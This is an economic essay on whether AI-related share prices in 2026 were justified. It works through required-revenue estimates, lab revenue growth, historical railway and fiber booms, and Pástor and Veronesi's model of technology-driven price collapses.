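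The shares rose a little after the announcement but fell 14% on November 20. The Nasdaq lost 5.28% that day, and the S&P 500 ended more than 10% below its recent high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Nvidia was down another 7% during trading on November 25, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

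Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts in line with the fall in chip share prices, so the shares' forward P/E dropped to its lowest level in several years. Yardeni's *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* (2026) describes the same pattern abroad, where earnings were still climbing while valuations fell. Some analysts did lower their share price targets. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semiconductor PEs at 2022 lows* (2026) reports that Tristan Guerra of the investment bank Baird cut his target for Nvidia from $500 to $200, though his reason was the company's handling of exports to China.

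### Falling profits or cheap shares

Either investors expect profits that analysts have yet to mark down, or they have pushed sound companies' shares too low.

The pattern of share price falls across the industry supports the view that investors expect lower profits. A Goldman Sachs basket of memory-chip shares had lost 51% since June. The seven biggest technology companies did much better and, as a group, were still up for the year on the day before the November 5 crash. An end to the spending surge would hurt companies in roughly that order, because suppliers would lose revenue while hyperscalers would save cash.

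Spending on this scale has also become hard to sustain. 钛媒体 calculates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion they took in from their operations. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that the industry would have to turn from its own cash to debt, and that the boom's survival depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Further growth in chip orders now depends on lenders and new shareholders, and on the hyperscalers' own confidence. Baird counted almost as many canceled data center projects in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 together.

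Nvidia's good results do little to refute this view. According to 钛媒体, Bank of America found from four past cycles that chip shares usually fall six to nine months before chip sales do, so sales should still have been rising in November whether or not investors were right. But the bank's finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because it starts from past declines in sales and leaves out the times when chip shares fell and sales kept growing.

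The case that the shares became cheap starts with customers' continued spending. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, the source of the quoted phrase in MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026), pointed out that large technology companies were still spending heavily. Most of the biggest cloud companies kept or raised their spending plans in October. OpenAI repeated after the election that it would spend $600 billion on computing power by 2030, and the data center operator CoreWeave reported $132.5 billion of unfilled orders.

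This is good evidence about 2027 but weaker evidence about later years, because a full order book shows what customers intend to buy while the boom lasts. Cisco's chief executive saw no slowdown five months before the company's quarterly sales peaked.

A better argument that the shares are cheap is that investors sold partly for reasons that had little to do with lasting profits. Votes against data centers may delay construction more than they prevent it, and Yardeni calls the backlash a "speed bump". If all of a company's future profits arrived one year late, its shares would lose about 9% of their value, assuming investors require a 10% return. That could explain much of the 12% fall on November 5, but not the 40% fall since June, most of which came before the election.

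Huang's departure can't explain the crash either, since Nvidia had lost most of the $1.4 trillion it shed between early October and November 10 before the affair became public. Interest rates can't explain it because they affect all shares, and a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight set a record in the week of the crash.

So investors were worried about AI profits in particular, but prices did not imply that most of them expected a collapse. On November 10 Nvidia was worth $4.07 trillion, or about 16 times a year's profit at its October-quarter rate. If profits stayed level, investors requiring a 10% return would pay only 10 times earnings, so the price still included some growth. It may have been an average of two outcomes, one in which spending kept growing and one in which it collapsed. If Nvidia were worth 25 times its current profit in the first case and 5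 times in the second, and the two were equally likely, a fair price would be 15 times profit.

Ratios that use average profits are less reassuring than the forward P/E. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) shows forward multiples for the largest technology companies well down in November, while CAPE for the whole market, which averages ten years of earnings, remained very high. The two ratios differ mostly because the forward P/E assumes that boom-year profits will last, while CAPE gives those years less weight.

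If Bank of America's pattern holds, chip sales will start to fall six to nine months after the June peak, between late December 2026 and late March 2027. If they are still growing strongly by the middle of 2027, and the hyperscalers have not cut their plans, the investors who sold in the autumn will have been wrong at least about the timing.

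## What AI spending would have to earn

Chip makers will keep getting orders only if the equipment pays off for the companies that buy it. Investors can test this by comparing what a machine costs with the cash it will bring in before it wears out.

### A machine that costs $100

Suppose the machine lasts six years and the investors who paid for it require a return of 10% a year. If it brings in the same amount of cash, *C*, at the end of every year after running costs, it pays for itself when

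100 = *C*/1.10 + *C*/1.10² + … + *C*/1.10⁶

The right-hand side equals 4.355 × *C*, so *C* must be about $23. Over six years this adds up to $138, of which $100 recovers the cost and $38 is the investors' return.

Customers have to pay more than $23 a year, because electricity, staff and repairs also cost money. If half of the revenue is left after those costs (a 50% cash margin), the machine needs $46 of revenue a year. Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

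| Life | Required return | Cash margin | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | 50% | $23 | $46 |
| 6 years | 10% | 70% | $23 | $33 |
| 6 years | 15% | 50% | $26 | $53 |
| 4 years | 10% | 50% | $32 | $63 |
| 4 years | 15% | 50% | $35 | $70 |

The dispute over how long chips last therefore matters as much here as it does for reported profits. Delay also raises the requirement. If the six-year machine stands idle for its first year, it must earn $58 a year for the other five. But part of the money goes into buildings and power equipment, which last much longer than chips. If $40 of every $100 buys things that last twenty years, the requirement falls from $46 a year to about $37.

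interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, reports a simpler version by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. He estimates that roughly $750 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 will need about $1.5 trillion from final customers over the life of the equipment. For everything built since the release of ChatGPT, he puts the minimum at about $3 trillion. Two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent is what a 50% margin requires if investors only want their money back. If they also want 10% a year, the six-year machine has to bring in $2.76 for each dollar.

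### Bernstein and Cummings: revenue against spending

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (September 2026), Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings make a fuller calculation for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. They take as given what these companies have spent or will spend on AI each year, and calculate the revenue whose discounted value would cover it. Their low estimate assumes the companies earn only their cost of capital, which is the average return their lenders and shareholders require. Their high estimate assumes AI is as profitable as the companies' existing businesses.

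Since 2024, they estimate, the six companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI and earned $277 billion of revenue from it. The gap of almost $1 trillion proves little by itself, since any fast-growing investment would have one. A more informative figure is the revenue the companies need to justify what they have already spent, which is $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion over the next six years, or $2.00 to $3.20 for each dollar invested. In the next year alone they need $520–850 billion, roughly three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue, which implies that they earned about $180 billion in 2026.

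Bernstein and Cummings mean that AI revenue has to reach a level three to four and a half times as high and stay near it. Press reports have misstated this. Peck (2026), for example, wrote in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue next year and in every year of the following decade. Even tripling it ten times would multiply revenue by about 59,000.

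Their claim that revenue must rise 13- to 45-fold in six years is also hard to reconcile with their totals. Revenue of $180 billion a year, growing 25% annually, would total about $2.5 trillion over six years, enough to meet the low estimate. Earning back the cost of the equipment already in place is the easier part of the problem.

The equipment that the companies have yet to buy would be harder to pay off. Using industry forecasts, Bernstein and Cummings expect the six companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. To break even, they would need $13.1–18.7 trillion of revenue from AI over the next ten years, about as much as they earned from everything in the past ten. Chips wear out fast, so that revenue has to come soon. In 1900, electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power, and it took another thirty years to reach 80%. If businesses adopted AI at that speed, today's chips would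 wear out before most of them became customers.

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that several independent estimates agree that the industry needs an extra $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in revenue by 2030. Because these analysts all start from the same spending plans and use similar discounting, they would probably agree on the requirement even if they were all wrong about future revenue. The consulting firm Bain had earlier put the requirement at $2 trillion and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short, according to *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Bain assumed $500 billion a year of data center construction, which the companies have already exceeded.

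The calculation is also sensitive to interest rates. Peck points out that Bernstein and Cummings assume no large increase in the cost of capital, although rates were rising. She adds that Goldman Sachs also found AI revenue below break-even, but was more optimistic that the investments would eventually pay off.

### Wachter and Wachter: the boom that firms seem to expect

The same arithmetic can be run in reverse, by assuming that the companies know what they are doing and working out what they must be expecting. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, do this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They start with the five companies' capital expenditure in 2022, $155 billion, and treat it as the amount needed to replace worn-out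 equipment. If equipment loses a quarter of its value every year, the companies must have owned $620 billion of it.

From 2024 to 2027, the companies will spend $2,452 billion, counting forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. In the model, a company whose AI business becomes *m* times as productive wants *m* times as much equipment. The companies therefore go from the $465 billion left over from the old stock to $620*m* billion in one step, and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years. Total spending is

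620*m* − 465 + 3 × 0.25 × 620*m* = 2,452

which gives *m* = 2.69. The spending makes sense only if AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. With a smaller gain, the companies are destroying value.

The required return, which the Wachters put at 15% a year after inflation elsewhere in the paper, cancels out of this equation because it is the same before and after the boom. How fast equipment wears out does matter. If equipment lost a sixth of its value each year instead of a quarter, *m* would fall to about 2.3. The Wachters also point out that some of the spending in 2022 had nothing to do with AI. Excluding it would make the implied boom larger.

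A productivity gain of that size would raise US output by only about 5% by 2030, because the AI sector was small to begin with. The Wachters think the companies are also allowing for further breakthroughs, so they add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years:

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra US output by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
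|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441bn |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186bn |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192bn |

In the top row, the hyperscalers' spending up to 2027 would have been justified, but investment would still settle 60% below its 2027 level, which would hurt chip makers. An earnings bubble can therefore burst even if every customer invested wisely.

The two studies differ mainly in what they take for granted:

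| | Bernstein and Cummings | Wachter and Wachter |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | The same, without SpaceX |
| Spending | AI investment since 2024, with forecasts to 2030 | All capital expenditure, 2024–2027 |
| Life of equipment | Five to six years for chips | Loses a quarter of its value a year |
| Required return | Cost of capital, or the return on existing businesses | 15% after inflation |
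| Starting point | Estimated AI revenue so far | Managers are not wasting money |
| Conclusion | The needed revenue looks implausible | Managers expect a very large boom |

The Wachters disagree with Bernstein and Cummings about whether to believe the managers, but their numbers are not far apart. The Wachters' AI sector produces about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, up from $870 billion before the boom. That increase of roughly $1.5 trillion is on the way to the $2.4–3.0 trillion in revenue that Bernstein and Cummings say the industry will need by 2030, though the comparison is rough because output and revenue are different measures.

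The Wachters acknowledge that their method shows only what managers believe, and they mention that telecom companies in the late 1990s believed in their fiber networks too. They also warn that companies may overinvest if each expects to win a market that only one can win, so they repeat the calculation for each company as though it would be the sole survivor. The implied gain ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, whose spending started from only $5 billion. Even then, the boom has to be large, but this calculation can't show whether managers are right to expect it.

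Other economists expect far less from AI. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a forecast by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 1.1–1.6% to GDP over ten years. For the United States that is about $350–500 billion a year, and AI companies could not charge customers more than that for long. If Acemoglu is right, the companies are overspending enormously. But he published the forecast in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now, so the spending is at least as good a reason to doubt the forecast as the forecast is to doubt the spending.

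### What counts as AI revenue

No hyperscaler reports its AI revenue in a form that would settle the question, so Bernstein and Cummings' estimate of $180 billion for 2026 depends on their judgment about which sales count. In their October article, they say the required $2.4–3.0 trillion is five to six times current revenue on the most generous assumptions, which implies current revenue of $400–500 billion. To reach the low end of the required range in 2030, revenue would have to nearly double every year from $180 billion, or grow by just under 50% a year from $500 billion.

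Cloud sales offer a partial check. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $39 billion more cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. Some of that growth didn't come from AI, but the figure also leaves out the AI revenue they already had a year earlier. If all three businesses kept growing at the same rates for one more year, they would add another $262 billion. The total of about $420 billion would fall short of the $520 billion that Bernstein and Cummings require for the next year, but it leaves out Oracle, SpaceX, Meta and Google's own products. The low end of their range would be hard to reach, but the companies could do it.

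Some optimists object that counting only hyperscalers' revenue misses the large share of the money that goes to AI labs. But adding the two together would be worse, because it would count some of the money twice. If a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for computing power, the industry has $100 of revenue from outside, not $160. A test of whether data centers pay should count the $60, while a test of whether the whole industry pays should count the $100 and also subtract the lab's other costs.

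Money from labs is also less certain than money from ordinary customers, because investors supply much of it. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs data showing that OpenAI's revenue and financing from its suppliers together covered 17% of its operating costs, while outside investors covered 75%. Bernstein and Cummings say the required revenue is even higher if one excludes payments between companies with ownership ties.

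### How fast the labs are growing

The strongest argument against the pessimists is how fast the labs' revenue is growing. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) add up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales extrapolated to a full year). The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The two writers know of few companies, if any, that have grown so fast at that size.

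Growth has since slowed, at least at OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Landymore. It had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders said existing customers were not spending more. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* its advertising and cybersecurity businesses were growing.

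Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year, which together with OpenAI's $50 billion makes $118 billion. That is a twentieth of the $2.4 trillion that the industry would need in 2030. Hyperscalers also sell AI directly, so the labs don't have to earn all of it. If they did, their combined revenue would have to more than double every year for four years. That is slower than their growth since 2023, but much faster than OpenAI's growth this autumn. OpenAI's two flat months after a poorly received model are too little evidence of a lasting slowdown.

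Bernstein and Cummings also compare the labs' losses with those of companies that later succeeded. In 2025, Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. That was more than twice Uber's rate of loss in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison already looks dated for Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and lost three cents per dollar of revenue in the third.

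Before Anthropic went public, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) also calculated, in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, that the company would need $519 billion of revenue in 2031 to justify its valuation. They assume that its shares return 10% a year until 2031 and then trade at 21.3 times earnings, and that the company keeps 23.7% of its revenue as net profit. For a company worth $2 trillion today, those assumptions give about $640 billion. The $519 billion figure fits a value of about $1.6 trillion, which is close to Anthropic's valuation at its public offering.

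They add that $519 billion is more than 14 times what Google earned after its first five years as a public company. But Anthropic's sales are already running at $68 billion, nearly twice Google's figure, and would need to grow by about 50% a year for five years to reach $519 billion. That would be extraordinary for a company of its size, though a sharp slowdown from this year. The filing also showed $795 billion of commitments for computing power over ten years, about $516 billion of it broadly non-cancelable, so slower growth would quickly become a problem.

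Another economist, Dean Baker (2026), argues in *On the Money* that the labs will never break even. He estimates that they would have to earn at least $1 trillion a year, and more likely $1.5 trillion. He says that hardly anyone needs the most advanced models and that the cheap ones can't earn that much. His claim about demand is hard to believe when Anthropic's revenue has risen twelvefold in a year, but his argument about price is more serious.

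### AI in existing products and spending to defend a business

Meta does not sell computing power, so a count of cloud sales includes none of its AI revenue. Its AI earns money by making its advertisements more effective and keeping people on its apps longer, which KPMG (2025) calls "indirect monetization". Activant Capital, an investment firm, considers the build-out rational partly because Google and Meta are finding new revenue this way. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, calls such gains far from certain.

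Measuring Meta's gains from AI requires a guess about what it would have earned without AI, but the size of the gain it needs is easier to calculate. Meta plans to spend about $140 billion in 2026. To earn a 10% return over six years, that spending must bring in $32 billion of cash a year. Extra advertising revenue costs little to serve. If Meta keeps 80% of it, it needs an extra $40 billion of revenue a year, or 16% of its present revenue of about $250 billion. If it spends as much again in 2027, it needs another $40 billion a year.

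Some spending brings in no new revenue and still makes sense. Suppose two search companies each earn $50 billion a year, and each could buy AI equipment that costs it $23 billion a year over its life. A company that buys while its rival does not takes $25 billion of the rival's earnings:

| | Rival buys | Rival does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Company buys** | $27bn | $52bn |
| **Company does not buy** | $25bn | $50bn |

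The figures show what the company earns after paying for its equipment. Whatever the rival does, the company earns $2 billion more by buying. Both therefore buy, and each earns $27 billion instead of $50 billion. Under a required-revenue test, the equipment would count as a failure because it brought in no new customers, although each company would have earned less if it had not bought while its rival did.

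If AI spending is mainly defensive, the managers are right to spend, but AI has made their companies less valuable than they were before it existed. In that case, their shares should have fallen when investors understood this, but share prices rose for most of the boom.

### Railways and unused fiber

Even if AI proves as useful as its builders hope, they may not be the ones who profit. Krugman points out that the internet was a very important technology, but the companies that spent the most on it in the 1990s did not capture much of the gain.

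In an older example, Britain's railway network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and in 1847 railway building absorbed about 7% of national income. AI is smaller by that measure. Peck cites an estimate, presented at the Brookings Institution, that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. Railway passenger numbers more than doubled between 1843 and 1850, but the length of track tripled, so each mile carried fewer people, and competing companies often served the same towns. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850.

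Reported profits gave little warning. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) describes George Hudson, who controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies. He kept his shareholders happy with generous dividends, some of which he paid out of capital rather than profit.

The railways lasted, however. A line that costs £100 and stays in use for fifty years has to earn only about £5.50 a year if investors require a 5% return.

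The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s ended the same way for different reasons. Smith (2025) recounts in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* that telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber across the United States. One cause was WorldCom's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. A company planning two years ahead from WorldCom's figure would have prepared for traffic to grow 157-fold, when it would really grow fourfold. Four years after the crash, between 85% and 95% of the fiber was still unused.

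Suppliers suffered along with the builders. Shares of Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from nearly $100 to about $1. Sales at Ciena, which made network equipment, dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million.

Networks and data centers are vulnerable to this because most of their costs come at the start. Once the equipment exists, its owner is better off accepting any price above running costs than leaving it idle. The six-year machine described earlier has $46 of revenue and $23 of running costs. If competition pushes its price down by 30% while customers use it just as much, revenue falls to $32 and $9 of cash is left. The owner keeps the machine running but recovers only about $40 of the $100 it cost. Someone who buys it from a bankrupt owner for $30 makes a good return. The technology can therefore be useful, heavily used and profitable for its second owner even though the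 first went bankrupt.

### Can AI users switch suppliers?

How far prices fall depends partly on how easily customers can leave. Furman contrasts AI with earlier technologies in which one company could keep almost all customers, as Google did with about 90% of web searches. Facebook was worth joining because other people were already on it, but people gain little from using the same AI model as their friends. Furman jokes that Claude will help a customer who complains about its price switch to ChatGPT. He also expects many people to stop paying for the latest model, which he compares to a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour. That speed matters to racing drivers but not to people who were content with 200.

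Some evidence supports him. Besides the customers who have capped their AI spending, Bernstein and Cummings mention AT&T, which has moved more of its work to open models that anyone can download for free. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI quickly, which shows that a big early lead gives little protection.

That overtaking can also support the opposite view. Free models were available all through 2026, yet customers paid Anthropic far more than the year before. Many of them must think a better model is worth the price. A company that has built one model into its software has to test a replacement before trusting it, and the more work AI does without supervision, the more damage an error does. Furman's argument is therefore stronger for casual users than for businesses that hand over whole tasks. But a business with a large AI bill can afford to test rivals, so switching costs may slow the fall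 in prices rather than prevent it.

Customer switching is less dangerous for hyperscalers than for labs. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still uses rented computers, and free models need computers too. Hyperscalers lose if customers move to smaller models that need much less computing power. Bernstein and Cummings note that they would also lose through their stakes in the labs.

How much work AI must do to earn the required revenue depends on how suppliers and users divide the gains. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, estimates that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year. If they can charge $100,000 for doing the work of one job, they need to do the work of 25 million. If competition lets them charge only $10,000, they need to do the work of 250 million, more than all the jobs in the United States. Each customer keeps far more of the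 benefit at the lower price, so the best outcome for the public may be the worst for the companies that built the data centers.

### Constructive and destructive bubbles

Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang distinguish two kinds of bubble, according to the abstract of their article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bernstein, Kovvali & Zhang on Constructive Bubbles* (2026). Financial bubbles grow out of borrowing, financial engineering and mispriced risk, and leave a fragile financial system and few lasting benefits. Bubbles in the real economy grow out of excitement about a technology that could make many people more productive. Investors still lose heavily when these burst, but the railroads, power grids or telecom networks remain. Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang want the law to steer speculation toward useful projects, protect vulnerable people from the crash and speed up the recovery.

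A bubble may be constructive because inventors keep only part of what their inventions are worth. Morck (2021) argues that companies therefore spend too little on research, and that manias may partly make up for it. Suppose a project costs $100, earns its investors $80 and gives other people benefits worth $120. Careful investors will refuse it, although society would gain $100. In a mania, investors fund it and lose $20, while other people gain $120. But if they also fund a second copy that nobody needs, total costs rise to $200 and the whole gain disappears. Whether a bubble was constructive therefore depends on how much of the building was duplicate.

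The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* rejects the idea that a bubble can be good. It accepts that fiber laid by telecom companies that went bankrupt later carried Netflix and YouTube, and that the recession after the dot-com crash was mild. But the recession was mild because the US government ran large deficits and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to 1%, which helped to inflate the housing bubble that ended in the 2008 financial crisis. This is a fair warning against counting the infrastructure a bubble leaves behind but not the harm that follows, though lenders and regulators were more to blame for 2008 than internet shares were.

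The two kinds of bubble can also overlap. US railroads were a new technology with obvious uses, but their builders' borrowing led to the panic of 1873. The same could happen with AI. Bernstein told Krugman that borrowing had hardly worried him in October 2025 but had since become an added concern.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a model in which temporary overvaluation funds enough new capital that the economy can permanently sustain a larger stock of it. Capital owners save more as they get richer, and their savings maintain the larger stock. If the optimism lasts long enough, the capital remains after share prices fall, but if it ends too early, the economy falls back to where it began.

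Fiber laid in 1999 was still in the ground to carry streaming video years later. At the Wachters' rate of depreciation, AI equipment would lose more than two-thirds of its value in four years. The buildings, power connections, software and trained engineers would last longer, but someone would have to keep buying new chips.

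## When a price that later collapses was reasonable

Suppose a share has a 10% chance of being worth $500 and a 90% chance of being worth $20. Ignoring discounting, its fair price is 0.10 × $500 + 0.90 × $20, or $68. Nine times in ten, a buyer at that price will lose about 70%, and the chart will look like a burst bubble even though the price was fair.

The crash is only weak evidence that $68 was too much. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of success was equally likely to have been 10% or 5%. At 5%, the share was worth $44, so buyers at $68 would have overpaid by more than half. The share falls to $20 in 90% of cases if the chance of success was 10%, and in 95% of cases if it was 5%. After the crash, the observer should therefore raise the probability that the share was overpriced from 50% to just 51%.

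It is easier to judge whether the price was reasonable by looking at many such shares. Ten of them cost $680 and return $680 on average, although there is a 35% chance that none succeeds. *Lifetime Earnings* (Bhojraj, Ochani and Rajgopal, 2022) compared the first-day prices of 16,386 companies with what they went on to earn. Only 17% survived until 2019, and 42% merged with other companies, but average lifetime earnings still slightly exceeded the first-day price. This is evidence about prices over the whole period, and buyers in a single year such as 1999 may still have paid too much.

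### "Small probabilities of infinity"

Jason Furman described an extreme version of this bet when he told Krugman why he hesitated to call AI a bubble. One reason was "small probabilities of infinity." He said the chance of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" need not be very high to justify its valuation.

If the payoff really were infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance would justify any price, so the argument needs a finite number to be of any use. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose that in ten years one AI lab earns a profit equal to some share of that, that investors then pay 20 times its profit, and that they require 10% a year until then. If the lab doesn't win, it is worth $500 billion today. Anthropic's public offering valued it at about $1.6 trillion, which would be a fair price at these probabilities:

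| Winner's profit as a share of world output | Its value in ten years | That value today | Chance of winning that justifies $1.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 trillion | $9 trillion | 13% |
| 3% | $72 trillion | $28 trillion | 4% |
| 10% | $240 trillion | $93 trillion | 1.2% |

Even the first row requires a profit of $1.2 trillion a year, more than four times what Nvidia earns now. Small changes in the probability also change the price a lot. In August, Gerut (2026) reported that Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, over twice the $965 billion of its last funding round. In the middle row, raising the chance of winning from 1.7% to 5.5% would explain the whole difference. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to say which figure is right.

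Competition would reduce the value of winning, and Furman himself thinks customers can switch models easily. ION Analytics' *Anthropic's record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warns that open-source rivals and a price war could undercut the company's revenue projections. The labs' chances of being the sole winner also can't total more than 100%. If investors priced eight labs as though each had a 13% chance, the total would be 104%, and at least one lab would be overpriced.

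A company that earned several percent of world output would also be an obvious target for governments. If a state took half of the winner's profits, through taxes, price controls or ownership, the chance needed in the first row would rise from 13% to 27%.

Finally, a dollar may be worth less in the world where the bet pays off, because people value an extra dollar less when they are rich. On one common assumption in economics, someone whose wealth has doubled values an extra dollar only a sixteenth as much. If AI made everyone twice as rich, even the bet in the last row would need well over a 10% chance of paying off. But for people who expect AI to take their jobs, a dollar in that world is worth more than a dollar now, so they might sensibly pay extra for AI shares as insurance.

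The argument can therefore justify a wide range of prices for an AI lab, but not every price. It is also not the only argument for Anthropic's valuation. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the valuation depended on a forecast of $190–200 billion of revenue in 2028. At $1.6 trillion, investors were paying about eight times the forecast revenue.

### Why uncertainty can raise a price

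Milder uncertainty can also raise a share's value. The columnist Justin Fox shows how in *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), using the constant-growth formula. A share pays a dividend of $1, and investors require a return of 10%. If dividends are certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 in one case and $100 in the other, so its fair price is $55.56. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price will drop by 64%, although their average growth forecast has not changed.

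The size of this effect depends on how long the growth lasts. If the 1% or 9% growth lasts only 20 years and then becomes 5% in both cases, the share is worth about $13 or $33, and the average is $22.80. Uncertainty then adds 14% to the price instead of 178%.

### How success can bring prices down

Fox was explaining the work of Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, two University of Chicago economists who argue that a technology boom can end in a crash even if every investor is rational. They set out the full argument in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009).

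In Pástor and Veronesi's model, a new technology appears in an economy that uses an older one. Switching the whole economy to it would change productivity by an unknown amount, as likely to be negative as positive. The switch uses up 10% of the economy's capital and is irreversible. Because switching at once would be reckless, a few small companies try the technology while everyone else watches their profits. After eight years, the rest of the economy switches if the estimated gain is large enough to outweigh the cost and the risk. At the start, the chance of that is only about 2%.

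In the early years, the companies using the technology are so small that its failure would hardly affect the total wealth of investors who own many different shares. Investors therefore require no extra return for bearing this risk, and their uncertainty raises the shares' value, as in Fox's example.

Good news about the technology then has two effects. Investors expect higher profits from the small companies, which pushes their shares up. But the whole economy also becomes more likely to switch to the technology, after which everyone's wealth will depend on how productive it turns out to be. Owning a mixture of shares would no longer protect investors from that risk, so they require a higher return, which pushes prices down. If good news raises expected growth from 4% to 5% and the required return from 8% to 10%, a fair share price falls by a fifth, from 25 times next year's dividend to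 20 times.

While the switch is unlikely, the effect on expected profits is stronger, so prices rise. As the switch approaches, the effect on the required return becomes stronger, and prices fall. In the average simulated revolution, the new companies' shares fall relative to book value (the net assets in their accounts) for five years. In a tenth of cases the fall takes less than 2.6 years. Established companies' shares decline slowly from the start.

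In this model the price collapses because the technology succeeds, not because the bet fails as in the two-outcome example. Investors in the model don't foresee the fall. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and investors earned the return they required on average across all of them. A boom and bust is typical only of the small fraction of histories in which the whole economy switched to the new technology. People later call those cases technological revolutions, so anyone who studies past revolutions will find what look like bubbles.

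### The railroads and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested these predictions on the two revolutions for which they had share prices. For the internet, they compared the Nasdaq index with shares on the older New York exchanges. For the railroads, they compared railroad shares with all others. A share's beta measures how much it tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, so a rising beta means the risk is harder for investors to spread.

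| | Internet | Railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of the new technology's shares | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 |
| Their yearly volatility | From 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002 | 33.5% in 1857, after a sharp rise |
| Their price | Quadrupled from 1996 to March 2000, then lost all of the gain by October 2002 | Fell 58.3% from June 1853 to October 1857 |
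| Other shares | A much smaller rise and fall | Fell 33.9% over the same period |
| Inferred date of the switch | 2002 | About 1857 |

The pattern fits the model closely. Productivity growth in the United States also rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, as the model predicts after a switch. The railroad evidence is weaker, because each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns and a banking panic struck in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices began to fall and the gap between yields on risky and safe bonds began to widen months before the panic.

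A more serious weakness is that they infer the date of the switch partly from the share data. The model predicts that beta peaks and share prices reach their lowest point when the economy switches, and they choose 2002 largely because both happened then. They acknowledge that they are testing the model and the date together, which is a version of the joint-hypothesis problem.

They also report mixed results from other researchers. Hoberg and Phillips, who studied industry booms between 1972 and 2004, found strong support for the model in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones. Chip design and cloud computing are each dominated by a few companies, so this result gives little reason to expect AI to follow the model.

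### Nasdaq in March 2000

An older dispute is whether technology share prices could be justified at the time. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, Ofek and Richardson (2002) studied 400 internet companies as of February 2000. The group was losing money, so they generously assumed that each kind of company already had the profit margin of its established counterpart. The shares still cost 605 times those assumed earnings.

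For that multiple to fall to 20 in ten years while investors earned 16% a year, earnings had to grow by 63.1% a year, or 133-fold in total. Between 1951 and 1998, only the best 2% of companies grew by more than 31.3% a year over a decade, and an entire sector had to grow twice as fast as that. Ofek and Richardson base their case on what buyers had to believe before the crash, and do not treat the crash itself as proof. They accept that changed expectations could explain both the rise and the fall.

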